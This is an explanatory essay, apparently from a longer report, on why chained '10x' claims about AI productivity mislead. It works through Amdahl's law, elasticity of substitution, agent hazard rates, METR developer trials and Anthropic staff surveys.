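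But spending depends on price as well as usefulness. The company that switched from letters to scripts spent $1,000 a month before and after the switch, even though it preferred the scripts. If it had needed only a fixed number of scripts, its spending would have fallen as AI improved. Spending can also rise without any improvement in the product, because more people have heard of it. Growth in AI companies' revenue therefore doesn't directly measure how much AI has improved.

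A customer's profit is a better guide in one respect, because it subtracts the price of the service. But profit can understate how useful the AI is. If one law firm halves its costs with AI, its profit should rise. If every law firm does the same, competition will force them to lower their fees, and their profits may return to where they started while their clients pay less for legal work. Profit can also overstate usefulness. A company that uses AI advertising to win customers from a rival earns more profit, but its gain is largely the rival's loss.

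METR describes a measure that avoids some of these problems: how much a customer saves by using AI instead of paying a person for an equally good result. The saving depends on how much the customer spends, as in this invented example.

| Spending on AI | Cost of a person doing equally good work | Saving | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $1,000 | $900 | 10x |
| $500 | $1,500 | $1,000 | 3x |
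| $1,000 | $1,700 | $700 | 1.7x |

Spending $500 is the best choice because it saves the most, even though the multiplier is much higher at $100. A company could truthfully advertise the $100 option as "10x cheaper than a person", but its customers would save more with the $500 option.

Savings also don't multiply from one release to the next. If a person charges $1,000 for a job and successive AI models charge $100, $10 and $1, the price falls tenfold with each model and 1,000-fold overall. The customer saves $900, $990 and $999 respectively, so the last two tenfold improvements together add only $99. Those two improvements could be worth far more if the customer orders thousands of extra jobs at the lower price. But nobody was willing to pay $1,000 for those jobs, so we would have to find out what each is worth.

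## Why can a tenfold gain on one task mean far less, or far more, for the whole job?

Most jobs consist of many tasks, and a new tool rarely speeds them all up equally. In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl described this problem in computers, where adding processors speeds up only some parts of a program. The formula known as Amdahl's law applies to any job that people do one part after another.

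### When only part of the job speeds up

Suppose a job takes one day, and a new tool works s times as fast on a task that fills a share p of that day. The task now takes p/s of a day, while the rest still takes 1 − p. Dividing the old time by the new time gives

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

If half the job becomes 10x faster, the overall speedup is 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or 1.82x. If a second tool makes the same half 10x faster again, that half is now 100x faster than at the start, but the whole job is only 1.98x faster. The overall speedup can never exceed 2x, because the other half would still take as long as before even if the first half took no time. In general, the limit is 1/(1 − p), where p is the share of the original time spent on the part that gets faster.

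The chain argument gives 100x here because it multiplies the gains on the task. Multiplying the gains for the whole job, 1.82x for the first tool and 1.09x for the second, gives the correct total of about 1.98x.

Programmers have used this reasoning to reject claims that AI makes them ten times as productive. Willison (2025), in *No, AI is not Making Engineers 10x as Productive*, estimated that AI made him two to five times as productive at typing code, which he called a small portion of his work. He did not say how small, but if it were 20%, a 5x gain would make him 1.19x as fast overall. Coding tools have improved a great deal since then, but if they still helped only with that 20%, his overall speedup could not exceed 1.25x.

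The ceiling matters most for very large claims. A software engineer who posts as snewman applied Amdahl's law to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI at one stage speeds up AI research 250-fold. He imagines that the research involves 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the work. AI becomes vastly better than people at 150 of them and moderately better at 40, but doesn't help with the last ten. Those ten make up at least 1% of the work, so research can speed up at most 100-fold. He accepts that this is oversimplified. For example, an AI that chose excellent experiments might reduce the number needed, which would save time even on activities it couldn't speed up directly.

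The computer scientist Fred Brooks made a similar argument about programming in his 1986 essay *No Silver Bullet*. He divided the difficulties of software into "accidental" ones, which come from the tools programmers use, and "essential" ones, which come from the problem itself. Waiting for a slow computer is an accidental difficulty, and deciding exactly what a payroll system should do is an essential one. Better tools remove accidental difficulties. But Brooks pointed out that removing all of them would not make programmers ten times as productive unless they took up more than nine tenths of all effort.

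He therefore predicted that no single advance in technology or management would bring a tenfold improvement in productivity, reliability or simplicity within a decade. But he thought that a disciplined effort to develop and use many advances together should bring a tenfold improvement.

Amdahl's law shows how the same tenfold gain could have a small or large effect on a whole job, depending on how much of the job's time the task takes. Suppose a programmer's job consists of ten equally long activities. Making one of them 10x faster speeds up the job by only 10%. Making nine of them 10x faster makes the job 5.3x faster, and all ten tenfold gains together make it only 10x faster. The last gain nearly doubles the programmer's speed because, by then, the tenth activity takes up more than half of the remaining time.

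### When people shift their effort

People tend to do more of a task once it takes less time, but Amdahl's law assumes that they keep doing the same tasks in the same proportions. In an earlier online discussion of how much AI could speed up research, another commenter gave snewman the example of researchers who split their time equally between two lines of research, either of which can produce the same kind of progress. AI makes the first line 30x faster and is useless for the second. Amdahl's law gives an overall speedup of 1.9x. But the researchers could drop the second line and work only on the first, which might speed up progress more than tenfold, depending on how quickly they ran out of good ideas there. snewman agreed that this would have some effect.

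John Gustafson, another computer scientist, pointed out in 1988 that people who get a faster computer often run bigger problems on it instead of finishing the old ones sooner. Suppose someone spends five hours of a ten-hour day on a task, and still spends five hours on it after it becomes 10x faster. The new day's work would have taken 55 hours with the old tool, so the gain is 5.5x.

The two answers, 1.82x and 5.5x, differ for the same reason that the old and new baskets gave different results in the previous section. Amdahl's law measures how much faster we can do the old mix of work, and Gustafson's law measures how much longer the new mix would have taken before. Fisher's compromise between them is 3.16x.

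Economists describe how far people can shift their effort with the elasticity of substitution, usually written σ, a number for how easily more of one kind of work can replace another kind. Thomas Kwa of METR used it in a July 2026 note about researchers at Anthropic. He gives left and right shoes as an example of things that don't replace each other at all, and butter and margarine as an example of things that do. If β is the share of time that people used to spend on a task, g is the speedup on that task, and people divide their time as productively as possible, then

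overall gain = [β g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1)).

When σ is 0, the formula is Amdahl's law. When σ is 1, the formula divides by zero, but the overall gain approaches g^β as σ approaches 1. The table applies the formula to a task that used to make up half the job.

| Elasticity σ | After one 10x gain on the task | After two 10x gains | If the task took no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8x | 2.0x | 2x |
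| 0.5 | 2.3x | 3.3x | 4x |
| 1 | 3.2x | 10x | No limit |
| 2 | 5.5x | 50x | No limit |

With an elasticity of 1, successive gains multiply, but each tenfold gain on the task improves the whole job only 3.2x. Each further gain is worth less than the one before if the elasticity is below 1, and more if it is above 1, because people then spend more and more of their time on the faster task. So a forecaster who knows only that a task twice became 10x faster can't tell whether the whole job improved twofold or 50-fold.

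### What eight times as much code implies

Kwa estimated how much more research Anthropic's staff could do with AI. The company had reported that in the second quarter of 2026 each contributor merged eight times as much code per day into its shared codebase as in 2021 to 2024. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helped with nothing else. With an elasticity of 1, the uplift (the factor by which AI multiplies a person's output) is the square root of eight, or 2.83x.

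He then calculated what other elasticities would imply.

| Elasticity σ | Speedup in coding | Share of time now spent coding | Overall uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x |
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

The same eightfold rise in code output is consistent with very different speedups because researchers can change how long they spend coding. In the second row, they write code 23x faster but spend only 17% of their time on it, about a third as much as before, so they produce about eight times as much code. In the last row, they write code only 4.2x faster but spend nearly twice as much time on it, which also gives eight times as much code.

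The overall uplift hardly changes from row to row. If other work is the bottleneck, a huge speedup in coding frees up time for that work. If code can replace the other work, a much smaller speedup gives about the same uplift, because researchers can spend nearly all their time coding.

This agreement is partly luck. Kwa shows that the uplift is least sensitive to the elasticity when code output has risen by a factor of e², or about 7.4, which is close to eight. The elasticity would matter more if output had risen 50-fold. The answer would also have been much less certain if we had measured the speedup in coding instead of the amount of code. For an 8x speedup, the formula gives an uplift of 1.8x with an elasticity of 0 and 4.5x with an elasticity of 2.

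The eightfold figure also helps rule out some elasticities. With an elasticity of 0, researchers could never produce more than twice as much code, because they would have no use for more code without more of the other work. Kwa considers an elasticity of 0.3 implausible too, since it would mean researchers now spend only 3.5% of their time coding.

The model accounts less well for the value of the extra code. AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In an earlier METR trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If AI code at Anthropic is 1.83 times as long, which Kwa calls a "sketchy" central estimate, useful code has risen only 4.4-fold. He combined this with a second model, in which AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, and got an uplift of 1.8x to 2.1x.

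People also write code they would never have bothered with before. Kwa says METR's staff have used AI to diagram how all the tasks in a project depend on each other, and to redo a project's entire statistical analysis for a single check. He adds that some may write more code because it has become more fun.

His best guess is an uplift of about 2.5x. Others at METR disagree. Nate Rush thinks AI code might be 1.5 times as long and about half of it might have very little value, which would leave roughly 2.5 times as much real code. Under the simplest version of Kwa's model, that gives an uplift of only 1.6x. But the model counts only help with code, and Anthropic's staff reported larger gains in a survey.

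Even a correct uplift for researchers would not be the multiplier for AI progress, because progress also depends on computation. Kwa cites an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt that the pace of progress rises with the 0.55 power of researchers' speed and the 0.45 power of computation. If computation stays the same, the 2.83x uplift from eight times as much code makes progress 1.77x as fast. Each step in this calculation relies on an estimate that could be wrong.

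### When a tenfold gain is worth more than tenfold

A gain on one task can also be worth far more to the whole job when every step has to succeed, as every item did for a complete answer on the business-school cases. Suppose an AI agent, a program that carries out a task by itself, has to complete 50 steps, and one mistake ruins the result. If it fails at each step 10% of the time, independently of the other steps, its chance of finishing is 0.9^50, or 0.5%. A tenfold cut in the error rate, to 1% per step, raises that chance to 0.99^50, or 60%, which is 117 times as high. Another tenfold cut raises it to 95%, only 1.6 times as high.

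The same cut can have a very different effect on a longer or shorter task.

| Number of steps | Success with 10% errors per step | With 1% errors | With 0.1% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 60% | 95% |
| 500 | Almost never | 0.7% | 61% |

The second tenfold cut makes success only 1.05 times as likely on the five-step task, but 92 times as likely on the 500-step task. Both figures depend on the task length we chose, so neither is typical of the model.

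In this example, each tenfold cut in errors lets the agent complete tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success. It has an even chance of completing about seven steps with a 10% error rate per step, 69 with 1% and 693 with 0.1%. Its success rate on a given task doesn't rise by a steady factor in this way, which is one reason to measure progress by time horizons.

The 117-fold gain depends on errors being independent. Suppose instead that the agent fails at every step of one task in ten, because it doesn't understand that kind of task, and never fails at the other nine. Its average error rate per step is still 10%, but it completes 90% of its tasks. If a new model misunderstands only one task in 100, the average error rate falls tenfold, but the success rate rises only from 90% to 99%, a factor of 1.1.

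The calculation also assumes that the agent can't recover from a mistake. An agent that notices and fixes nine tenths of its errors is as reliable as one that makes a tenth as many and fixes none, so learning to check its work could help as much as a tenfold improvement at every step.

### Do AI agents have a half-life?

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that real agents behave roughly as if they faced a long series of independent steps. He used METR's tests and measured the length of each task in human time. In his model, an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute's worth of work, however far it has already got. Survival statistics calls this chance the hazard rate. If h is the agent's 50% time horizon, its chance of completing a task of length t is

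success = 2^(−t/h).

The horizon is then a half-life, like that of a radioactive substance, and doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. An agent with a one-hour half-life completes half of its one-hour tasks, a quarter of its two-hour tasks and an eighth of its three-hour tasks.

The model predicts that an agent's 80% horizon, the length of task it completes 80% of the time, is about 0.32 times its 50% horizon. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, METR had measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. That ratio is 0.25, which Ord considered close enough to the prediction given the noise in the data. For a 99% success rate, the model predicts a horizon about a seventieth as long as the 50% horizon.

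People did better on long tasks than this model would predict. They completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours and more than 20% of those that took 12 hours. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so a constant hazard rate would give a success rate of only 0.4%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting their earlier mistakes, but he noted that combining results from people of different ability would produce the same pattern.

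In February 2026 Ord concluded that his original version, which assumed a constant hazard rate, was probably wrong for AI agents, because a new analysis of METR's data had found a falling rate for every model. *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* describes the analysis, which allowed the hazard rate to rise or fall during a task. It used the Weibull curve, which replaces t/h in the formula with (t/h)^k. The hazard rate is constant if k is 1 and falls if k is below 1. The estimate of k was around 0.6 for AI agents and about 0.37 for people.

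The change makes a large difference far from the 50% horizon.

| Length of task | Success with a constant hazard rate | Success with k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the horizon | 93% | 84% |
| Equal to the horizon | 50% | 50% |
| Ten times the horizon | 0.1% | 6% |

Suppose the next model has a horizon ten times as long. It succeeds on 50% of tasks at that new horizon. With a constant hazard rate, this is 512 times the old model's success rate on the same tasks. With k at 0.6, it is only about eight times as high.

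Predictions for short tasks are just as uncertain. For a model with a 12-hour horizon, a constant hazard rate predicts 99% success on tasks of about ten minutes. A Weibull curve with k at 0.6 predicts 99% success only on tasks shorter than 40 seconds. METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve, and Ord says it predicts a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. He concludes that we don't know how long a task these agents can do with 99% reliability.

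*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) disputes the newer conclusion too, because tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. Suppose a model has a constant half-life of ten hours on easy tasks and ten minutes on hard ones, and a test contains equal numbers of both. It completes 47% of the one-hour tasks. If all tasks were equally difficult, we would expect it to complete 47% squared, or 22%, of the two-hour tasks. It completes 44%, because most of its successes were on easy tasks, and it usually completes the two-hour easy tasks as well. The hazard rate seems to fall with time, although it is constant within every task. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

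Zhao's solution is to have a model attempt each task more than once. If the hazard rate is constant, the model should succeed on both of two runs at a one-hour task as often as it succeeds on one run at a two-hour task of the same kind. If two runs both succeed more often than a single run on tasks twice as long, the hazard rate probably rises during a task. When Zhao applied this test to METR's older data, the results for all five leading models pointed to a rising rate. In METR's newer data, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times.

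This is some evidence against a falling hazard rate, but it relies on assumptions that researchers can't check with the data, including that long tasks have the same mix of difficulty as short ones and that a one-hour task behaves like the first hour of a longer one. Zhao thinks researchers will need to test the same task at several lengths to settle the question.

We have better evidence that runs of the same task are not independent. Zhao cites a finding that METR's repeated runs either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if they had been independent. Failures therefore cluster in particular tasks, as with the agent that misunderstood one task in ten. Because of this clustering, a forecaster should not expect a tenfold cut in average errors to produce the full 117-fold gain.

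### What happened at a company that wanted to double its output

Software companies record nearly everything their programmers produce, so we can check how much of a gain in coding carries over to the rest of the job. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double productivity within 12 months, measured by the number of merged pull requests (sets of code changes that a developer submits for others to check).

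The company reached its goal in the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, a gain of 2.09x. AI may not have caused all of this gain, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among developers whose AI use had stayed the same. Their main estimate of the gain from AI is 1.46x. A developer's output rose by about 12% at first, and the gain grew as they used AI more.

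Even 1.46x is uncertain, because developers chose when to start and how much to use the tools. Two other statistical methods gave average gains of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and his colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the numbers of new features and bug fixes both rose, so the developers did not reach the target just by splitting their work into smaller pieces. However, He and colleagues could not measure how much the added code was worth to the company or its customers.

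Checking the code became the bottleneck. The company's pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The company responded by having AI do more of the checking. AI reviewed about 84% of pull requests by the end, up from 19%. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%.

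This is a real example of people working around a bottleneck, and it explains how output could keep rising after human reviewers had fallen behind. It may also have lowered the quality of the work. The share of changes that developers had to undo did not rise, which is reassuring, but He and colleagues had no data on failures in use or on how easy the new code would be to maintain.

From July 2025 to April 2026, monthly spending per developer on the company's main AI coding tool rose about 20-fold, from $42 to $856, while pull requests per developer rose only 1.7-fold. The company put no limit on AI spending and had many new projects, where the gains were largest. In programs it started before 2022, output rose by only about 12%, which was not statistically significant. He and colleagues therefore consider their results closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

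### From lines of code to software that people use

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the gains further, from the first line of code to the finished product. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. They covered three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types; agents that work alongside the developer; and agents that work alone. The table shows their estimates of the combined gain from all three.

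| What they counted | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 |

A company could accurately say that the same tools make developers 17 times or 1.3 times as productive, depending on which row it chose. The last row leaves out agents that work alone because they can't release software themselves, so it doesn't include any indirect help they give with releases.

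The combined figures come from adding the gains of the three generations. For lines of code, the gains of 228%, 741% and 658% add up to about 1,630%, or 17.3x. Multiplying them as successive improvements would have given 209x. Adding is right for the two kinds of agent, because Demirer and colleagues measured both against what the developer produced before using agents. Whether to multiply the result by the gain from autocomplete depends on how many of those developers already had autocomplete. For releases, the two methods give nearly the same result, 1.31x by adding and 1.33x by multiplying.

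Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the human work at each stage, such as checking changes and deciding what to release. They estimate a low elasticity of substitution, 0.25, between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next. If the two matter equally at some stage and human effort stays fixed, even an unlimited supply of code would raise that stage's output by only 26%.

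Kwa, by contrast, thought an elasticity below 0.5 was implausible at Anthropic. The two estimates are not directly comparable, because the researchers in Kwa's estimate can move their time to whatever is holding them back, while Demirer and colleagues hold human effort fixed at the later stages. Anthropic's staff may also have found ways around bottlenecks that the average developer on GitHub has not.

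More software also did not lead to more use. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps and browser extensions had generally risen across four large marketplaces since mid-2025, sharply on two of them. But total use of new products in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, had not risen on any of the four. The added products may have been poor, or people may need more time to find them. The data also leave out software that companies make for their own staff or sell to other businesses, where the benefits could be larger.

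The two studies disagree about why the gains grew over time. He and colleagues found that output rose with a developer's accumulated use of AI, though they could not separate this from improvements in the models. Demirer and colleagues studied people who adopted Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as soon as it came out. Their gains rose sharply after Anthropic released a better model, which suggests the model mattered more than practice. If practice explains part of the growth, a forecaster who credits all of it to new models will expect too much from the next one.

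### Multipliers for a single task

Anthropic has reported a 52x speedup on a test in which its AI makes a piece of training code run faster. Like the 17.3x for lines of code, this multiplier belongs at the beginning of the chain. It compares one program's speed with that of the version the AI started from, so it also depends on how slow that version was. Engineers have probably already removed much of the waste from the code a company uses for its largest training runs, so AI would have less to gain there.

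A 52x speedup may make a researcher's whole job only slightly faster. Suppose she spends 5% of her time speeding up training code, and AI makes that work 52 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, her whole job becomes about 5% faster. If the faster code also lets her run more experiments, the benefit could be much larger, but we would have to measure that separately.

The share of code that AI writes can be misleading in the same way. In March 2025 Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Programmers who write only one line in ten themselves are not necessarily ten times as productive, and raising AI's share from 90% to 99% would not necessarily bring another tenfold gain.

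This assumes that people still write as many lines themselves as before, and that the AI's lines are as valuable as theirs. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from autumn 2025, estimated that the share of merged code at Anthropic written by AI was then closer to 50%. Its guess was that even 90% would make engineers less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce large amounts of low-value code. A reader objected that engineers are still responsible for the quality of the code they merge, and said that a gain of less than 4x would be surprising.

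The company that He and colleagues studied labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI by April 2026. If its developers had kept up their own work and added the AI's on top, the average developer would have gone from 21 pull requests a month to more than 200. The actual figure was 44, including only about four written without AI, because AI was now also doing most of the work that developers had previously done themselves.

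## How accurate are people's own estimates of large multiples?

Many "10x" claims are people's own estimates of how much a new tool has helped them. Checking these estimates requires knowing how long the same work would have taken without the tool, which users rarely find out. METR ran an experiment in 2025 to make that comparison.

### What developers believed and what METR measured

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who worked on large open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and it contained more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided whether the developer could use AI on each task, so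 the two groups of tasks should be about equally hard, apart from luck.

The developers completed 246 tasks, which took an average of two hours each. When they could use AI, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor, with Anthropic's models of the time. Becker and colleagues also asked economists and machine-learning experts to predict the result.

| Estimate | Change in time per task with AI | As a multiplier of speed |
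|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less | 1.64x |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less | 1.61x |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% less | 1.32x |
| Developers' belief after the study | 20% less | 1.25x |
| Measured result | 19% more | 0.84x |

The developers thought AI had made them 1.25x as fast, but it had slowed them down, so they overstated the multiplier by a factor of about 1.5. The experts overstated it by a factor of nearly two, even though they could earn up to $50 or $100 for an accurate forecast.

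The developers could generally tell long tasks from short ones. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI. The effect of AI is harder to judge because a developer does each task only once, either with AI or without it, and never sees how long it would have taken the other way. With AI, they spent less time writing code and looking things up, but they also had to write prompts, wait for answers and check the results. Some said that AI made the work easier, and they may have mistaken this for working faster.

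The slowdown is weak evidence about today's tools, because the models are old and the developers knew their code so well that AI could help them less. Becker and colleagues note that people starting a small project, or working on unfamiliar code, might have gained a great deal. The misjudgement is more useful to a forecaster, because people's ability to judge their own speed probably changes more slowly than AI does. But the evidence comes from only 16 people in one kind of work.

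### Newer tools and missing tasks

In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones, or speedups of 1.22x and 1.04x. Both confidence intervals include zero effect.

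METR considers these figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. If that estimate was right, the trial left out tasks on which AI gave a tenfold gain.

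An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take two hours each by hand and 1.8 hours with AI, and two tasks that take 20 hours each by hand and two with AI. If she submits only the first eight, METR measures a gain of 1.1x. Over all ten tasks, AI cuts her time from 56 hours to 18.4, a gain of 3x. But even the 3x could be misleading, because she might never have done the two long tasks by hand.

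METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to give up AI. Some developers worked on other tasks while an agent ran, so they had trouble saying how long anything took. One developer completed none of the tasks that METR had assigned to be done without AI.

METR thinks that its estimates are probably too low and that AI helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it calls its data very weak evidence of how much more. A later reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), used values chosen to favour a large speedup, to see how much selection might matter, and arrived at 20%. That is far from 10x, but no reanalysis can measure the speedup on tasks that developers never submitted.

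METR is considering other designs, including shorter trials at higher pay and giving everyone the same fixed tasks. It could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. That would make it harder for developers to be selective about tasks, but it might drive away even more of those who rely on AI.

### Asking people about speed and value

Surveys are cheaper than trials and can include people who would refuse to work without AI. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, asking separately about speed (how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI) and about the value of their work. The median answer was 3x for speed and between 1.4x and 2x on three differently worded questions about value.

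METR had expected an even larger gap, and gives an example of how one could arise. Suppose an academic spends a tenth of the week making a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI, and AI makes no difference to the rest of the week. The academic's overall speed rises to 3.9x (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30). But if the website hardly matters to the research, the value of the week's work barely changes.

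Seven people claimed a gain of at least 10x on two or more of the value questions, and METR examined their answers closely. It could see public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. It was suspicious of two more because their descriptions didn't match its sense of what AI agents could do. It thought another person had agents doing an impressive amount of work, though this was probably a gain in quantity rather than value. The last two hadn't given enough information to judge. METR didn't find a convincing 10x gain among the seven, but that is too few cases to show that such gains never happen.

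The median respondent, looking back, estimated the gain in March 2025 at 1.3x. METR notes that this matches what the developers in its first trial believed. However, that trial measured a slowdown, so the match shows only that the two groups held similar beliefs.

METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. METR weakly favors the explanation that the staff knew about the first trial and corrected their answers, though it accepts that they may have overcorrected. Also, only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may have had unusual experiences or strong opinions.

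### Anthropic's staff surveys

Anthropic has published its employees' estimates in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and safety tests. For Claude Opus 4.6, it surveyed 16 technical staff, who estimated that the model had raised their productivity by 30% to 700% (1.3x to 8x), with a mean of 152% (2.52x) and a median of 100% (2x).

With so few people, one answer can move the average a lot. If one person gave the 700% figure, leaving that person out would lower the mean from 152% to about 115%. The choice of people also matters, as the company's earlier surveys had focused on its heaviest users of AI and produced higher numbers. In an interview published the same month, Dario Amodei guessed that coding models gave a total speedup of perhaps 15% to 20%. He may have been describing the work as a whole, which would help explain why his figure is so much lower.

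Anthropic also asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher, either already or within three months with better supporting software. Five of the 16 thought it could or probably would. Some had given answers that seemed inconsistent with this, such as a very low estimate of their own productivity gain, so Anthropic contacted all five. Each either had been thinking of a different or easier standard or became more pessimistic on reflection. Nobody checked the productivity estimates in the same way, so we don't know how many would have changed.

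Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reported a larger gain. Staff compared working with the model to working without AI, and the geometric mean of their answers was about 4x, with a wide spread. METR describes the survey as a poll of 130 people on the workplace messaging service Slack.

### What would 4x mean?

In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt proposed a precise definition of the number. By his definition, AI is worth 4x if Anthropic would be equally happy to keep its AI tools or to give them all up and have every technical employee work four times as fast without getting tired. The speedup would apply to writing, thinking and meetings.

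Greenblatt thought this very unlikely to be true. He guessed about 1.55x overall and 1.75x for engineering work alone, though he had little confidence in either figure. He also believed well-informed employees who had thought about the question would answer closer to 1.5x than 4x.

Staff could easily have meant something else. Someone might reasonably say 4x because last week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI, even though they would have chosen different tasks if they hadn't had it. Someone else might imagine a company with four times as many people, which Greenblatt considers much less useful than people who work four times as fast. A reader of the Redwood Research post added that Greenblatt's own definition isn't perfect either, because even very fast employees would write less code by hand than AI writes for them now, and do more of other kinds of work.

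At the time, Anthropic had not published the question or said how long people spent on it. It later released more details, which Greenblatt welcomed. He cared about the wording because a true 4x would have shortened his estimate of the time until AI could take over coding, from about four years to about 1.3 years.

The two sides also disagreed about what a 4x gain would do to AI progress. Anthropic argued that the overall pace would less than double, and that doubling it would take roughly ten times as much uplift as staff had reported, or about 40x. Greenblatt started from the 0.55 power that Kwa borrowed from him in the previous section. If X is how many times as fast the staff work, his rough formula is

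pace of AI progress = 2/3 × X^0.55 + 1/3.

The last third is the progress that comes from larger training runs, which faster staff don't speed up. If X is 4, the pace of progress rises 1.75x, and an X of about 5.3 doubles it. A 40x uplift would raise the pace more than 5x, although Greenblatt trusts the formula only up to about 30x. The 5.3x and 40x figures are hard to reconcile if they refer to the same kind of uplift. Either Anthropic has a very different model of progress, or its survey measured something looser than Greenblatt's definition.

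### Dividing one survey by another

One reader of Greenblatt's post divided the 4x for Mythos Preview by the 2.52x for Opus 4.6 and concluded that the new model was 59% better for productivity. This is the chain argument run backwards. If q₀ is productivity without AI, and q₁ and q₂ are productivity with the older and newer models, then

(q₂/q₀) / (q₁/q₀) = q₂/q₁.

The division is valid only if q₀ is the same in both surveys, which is doubtful. Different people answered them, and they may have had different tasks in mind when they imagined working without AI.

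The two figures are also different kinds of average. The 4x is a geometric mean, but the 2.52x is an ordinary mean, which gives high answers more weight. If we divide by the median for Opus 4.6 instead, Mythos Preview looks 100% better. If we use the mean but leave out one answer of 700%, it looks 86% better.

Unlike multiplication, division cancels exaggeration if staff exaggerated by the same factor in both surveys. But it doesn't cancel unrelated errors. If each average is typically off by a factor of 1.5 because of such errors, the ratio is typically off by a factor of about 1.8, so the true figure could easily be anywhere from 0.9x to 2.8x. Other tests show that Mythos Preview was a large improvement, but these two surveys could not have established that. Greenblatt guessed that Opus 4.5, a slightly earlier model, had provided a gain of about 1.3x. Dividing his guess for Mythos Preview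 by that figure makes it only about 19% better than Opus 4.5.

### How errors multiply

A person who misjudges a gain is more likely to be off by some factor than by a fixed amount, and METR considers this plausible for its own survey. Suppose three successive products are each estimated to be 10x better than the one before, and one standard deviation of error is a factor of 3 in either direction. About two thirds of the true gains would then lie between 3.3x and 30x.

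If the errors are independent, some of them will partly cancel. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and the spread of a sum of k independent errors grows with the square root of k. So if each estimate is off by a factor f, the product of k estimates is off by a factor of

f^√k.

For three estimates, this is 3^1.73, or about 6.7. The claimed 1,000x therefore has a range of about 150x to 6,700x at one standard deviation, and about 22x to 45,000x at two.

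The result is quite different if people exaggerate every time, as in the first section's example of a maker who overstates each gain threefold.

| Number of "10x" steps | Claimed gain | Range if errors are independent | True gain if every step is overstated threefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10x | 3.3x to 30x | 3.3x |
| 3 | 1,000x | 150x to 6,700x | 37x |
| 6 | 1,000,000x | 68,000x to 15,000,000x | 1,400x |

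If the errors are independent, a longer chain gives a better estimate of the average step. After three steps, the average multiplier probably lies between about 5x and 19x, and after six, between about 6x and 16x. The product becomes less certain only because we raise that average to a higher power. If the errors share a bias, the average stays wrong by a factor of 3 however long the chain is. Asking more people doesn't help either, because if every answer is three times too high, so is their average.

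Real estimates probably fall between these cases. If the correlation between the logarithms of any two errors is 0.5, the range for three steps is about 68x to 15,000x. The forecaster therefore needs to know whether the estimators have a reason to err in the same direction.

### Why the errors often point the same way

When a company launches a product, it naturally shows the tasks that improved most. This exaggerates the gain even if the company reports its measurements honestly. Suppose a company tests a new model on 20 tasks, and the true gain is 2x on all of them, but each measurement is typically off by a factor of 1.5. The largest of the 20 measured gains will usually be a little over 4x. If the company advertises the largest gain at three such launches in a row, the advertised gains multiply to about 75x, while the true combined gain is 8x.

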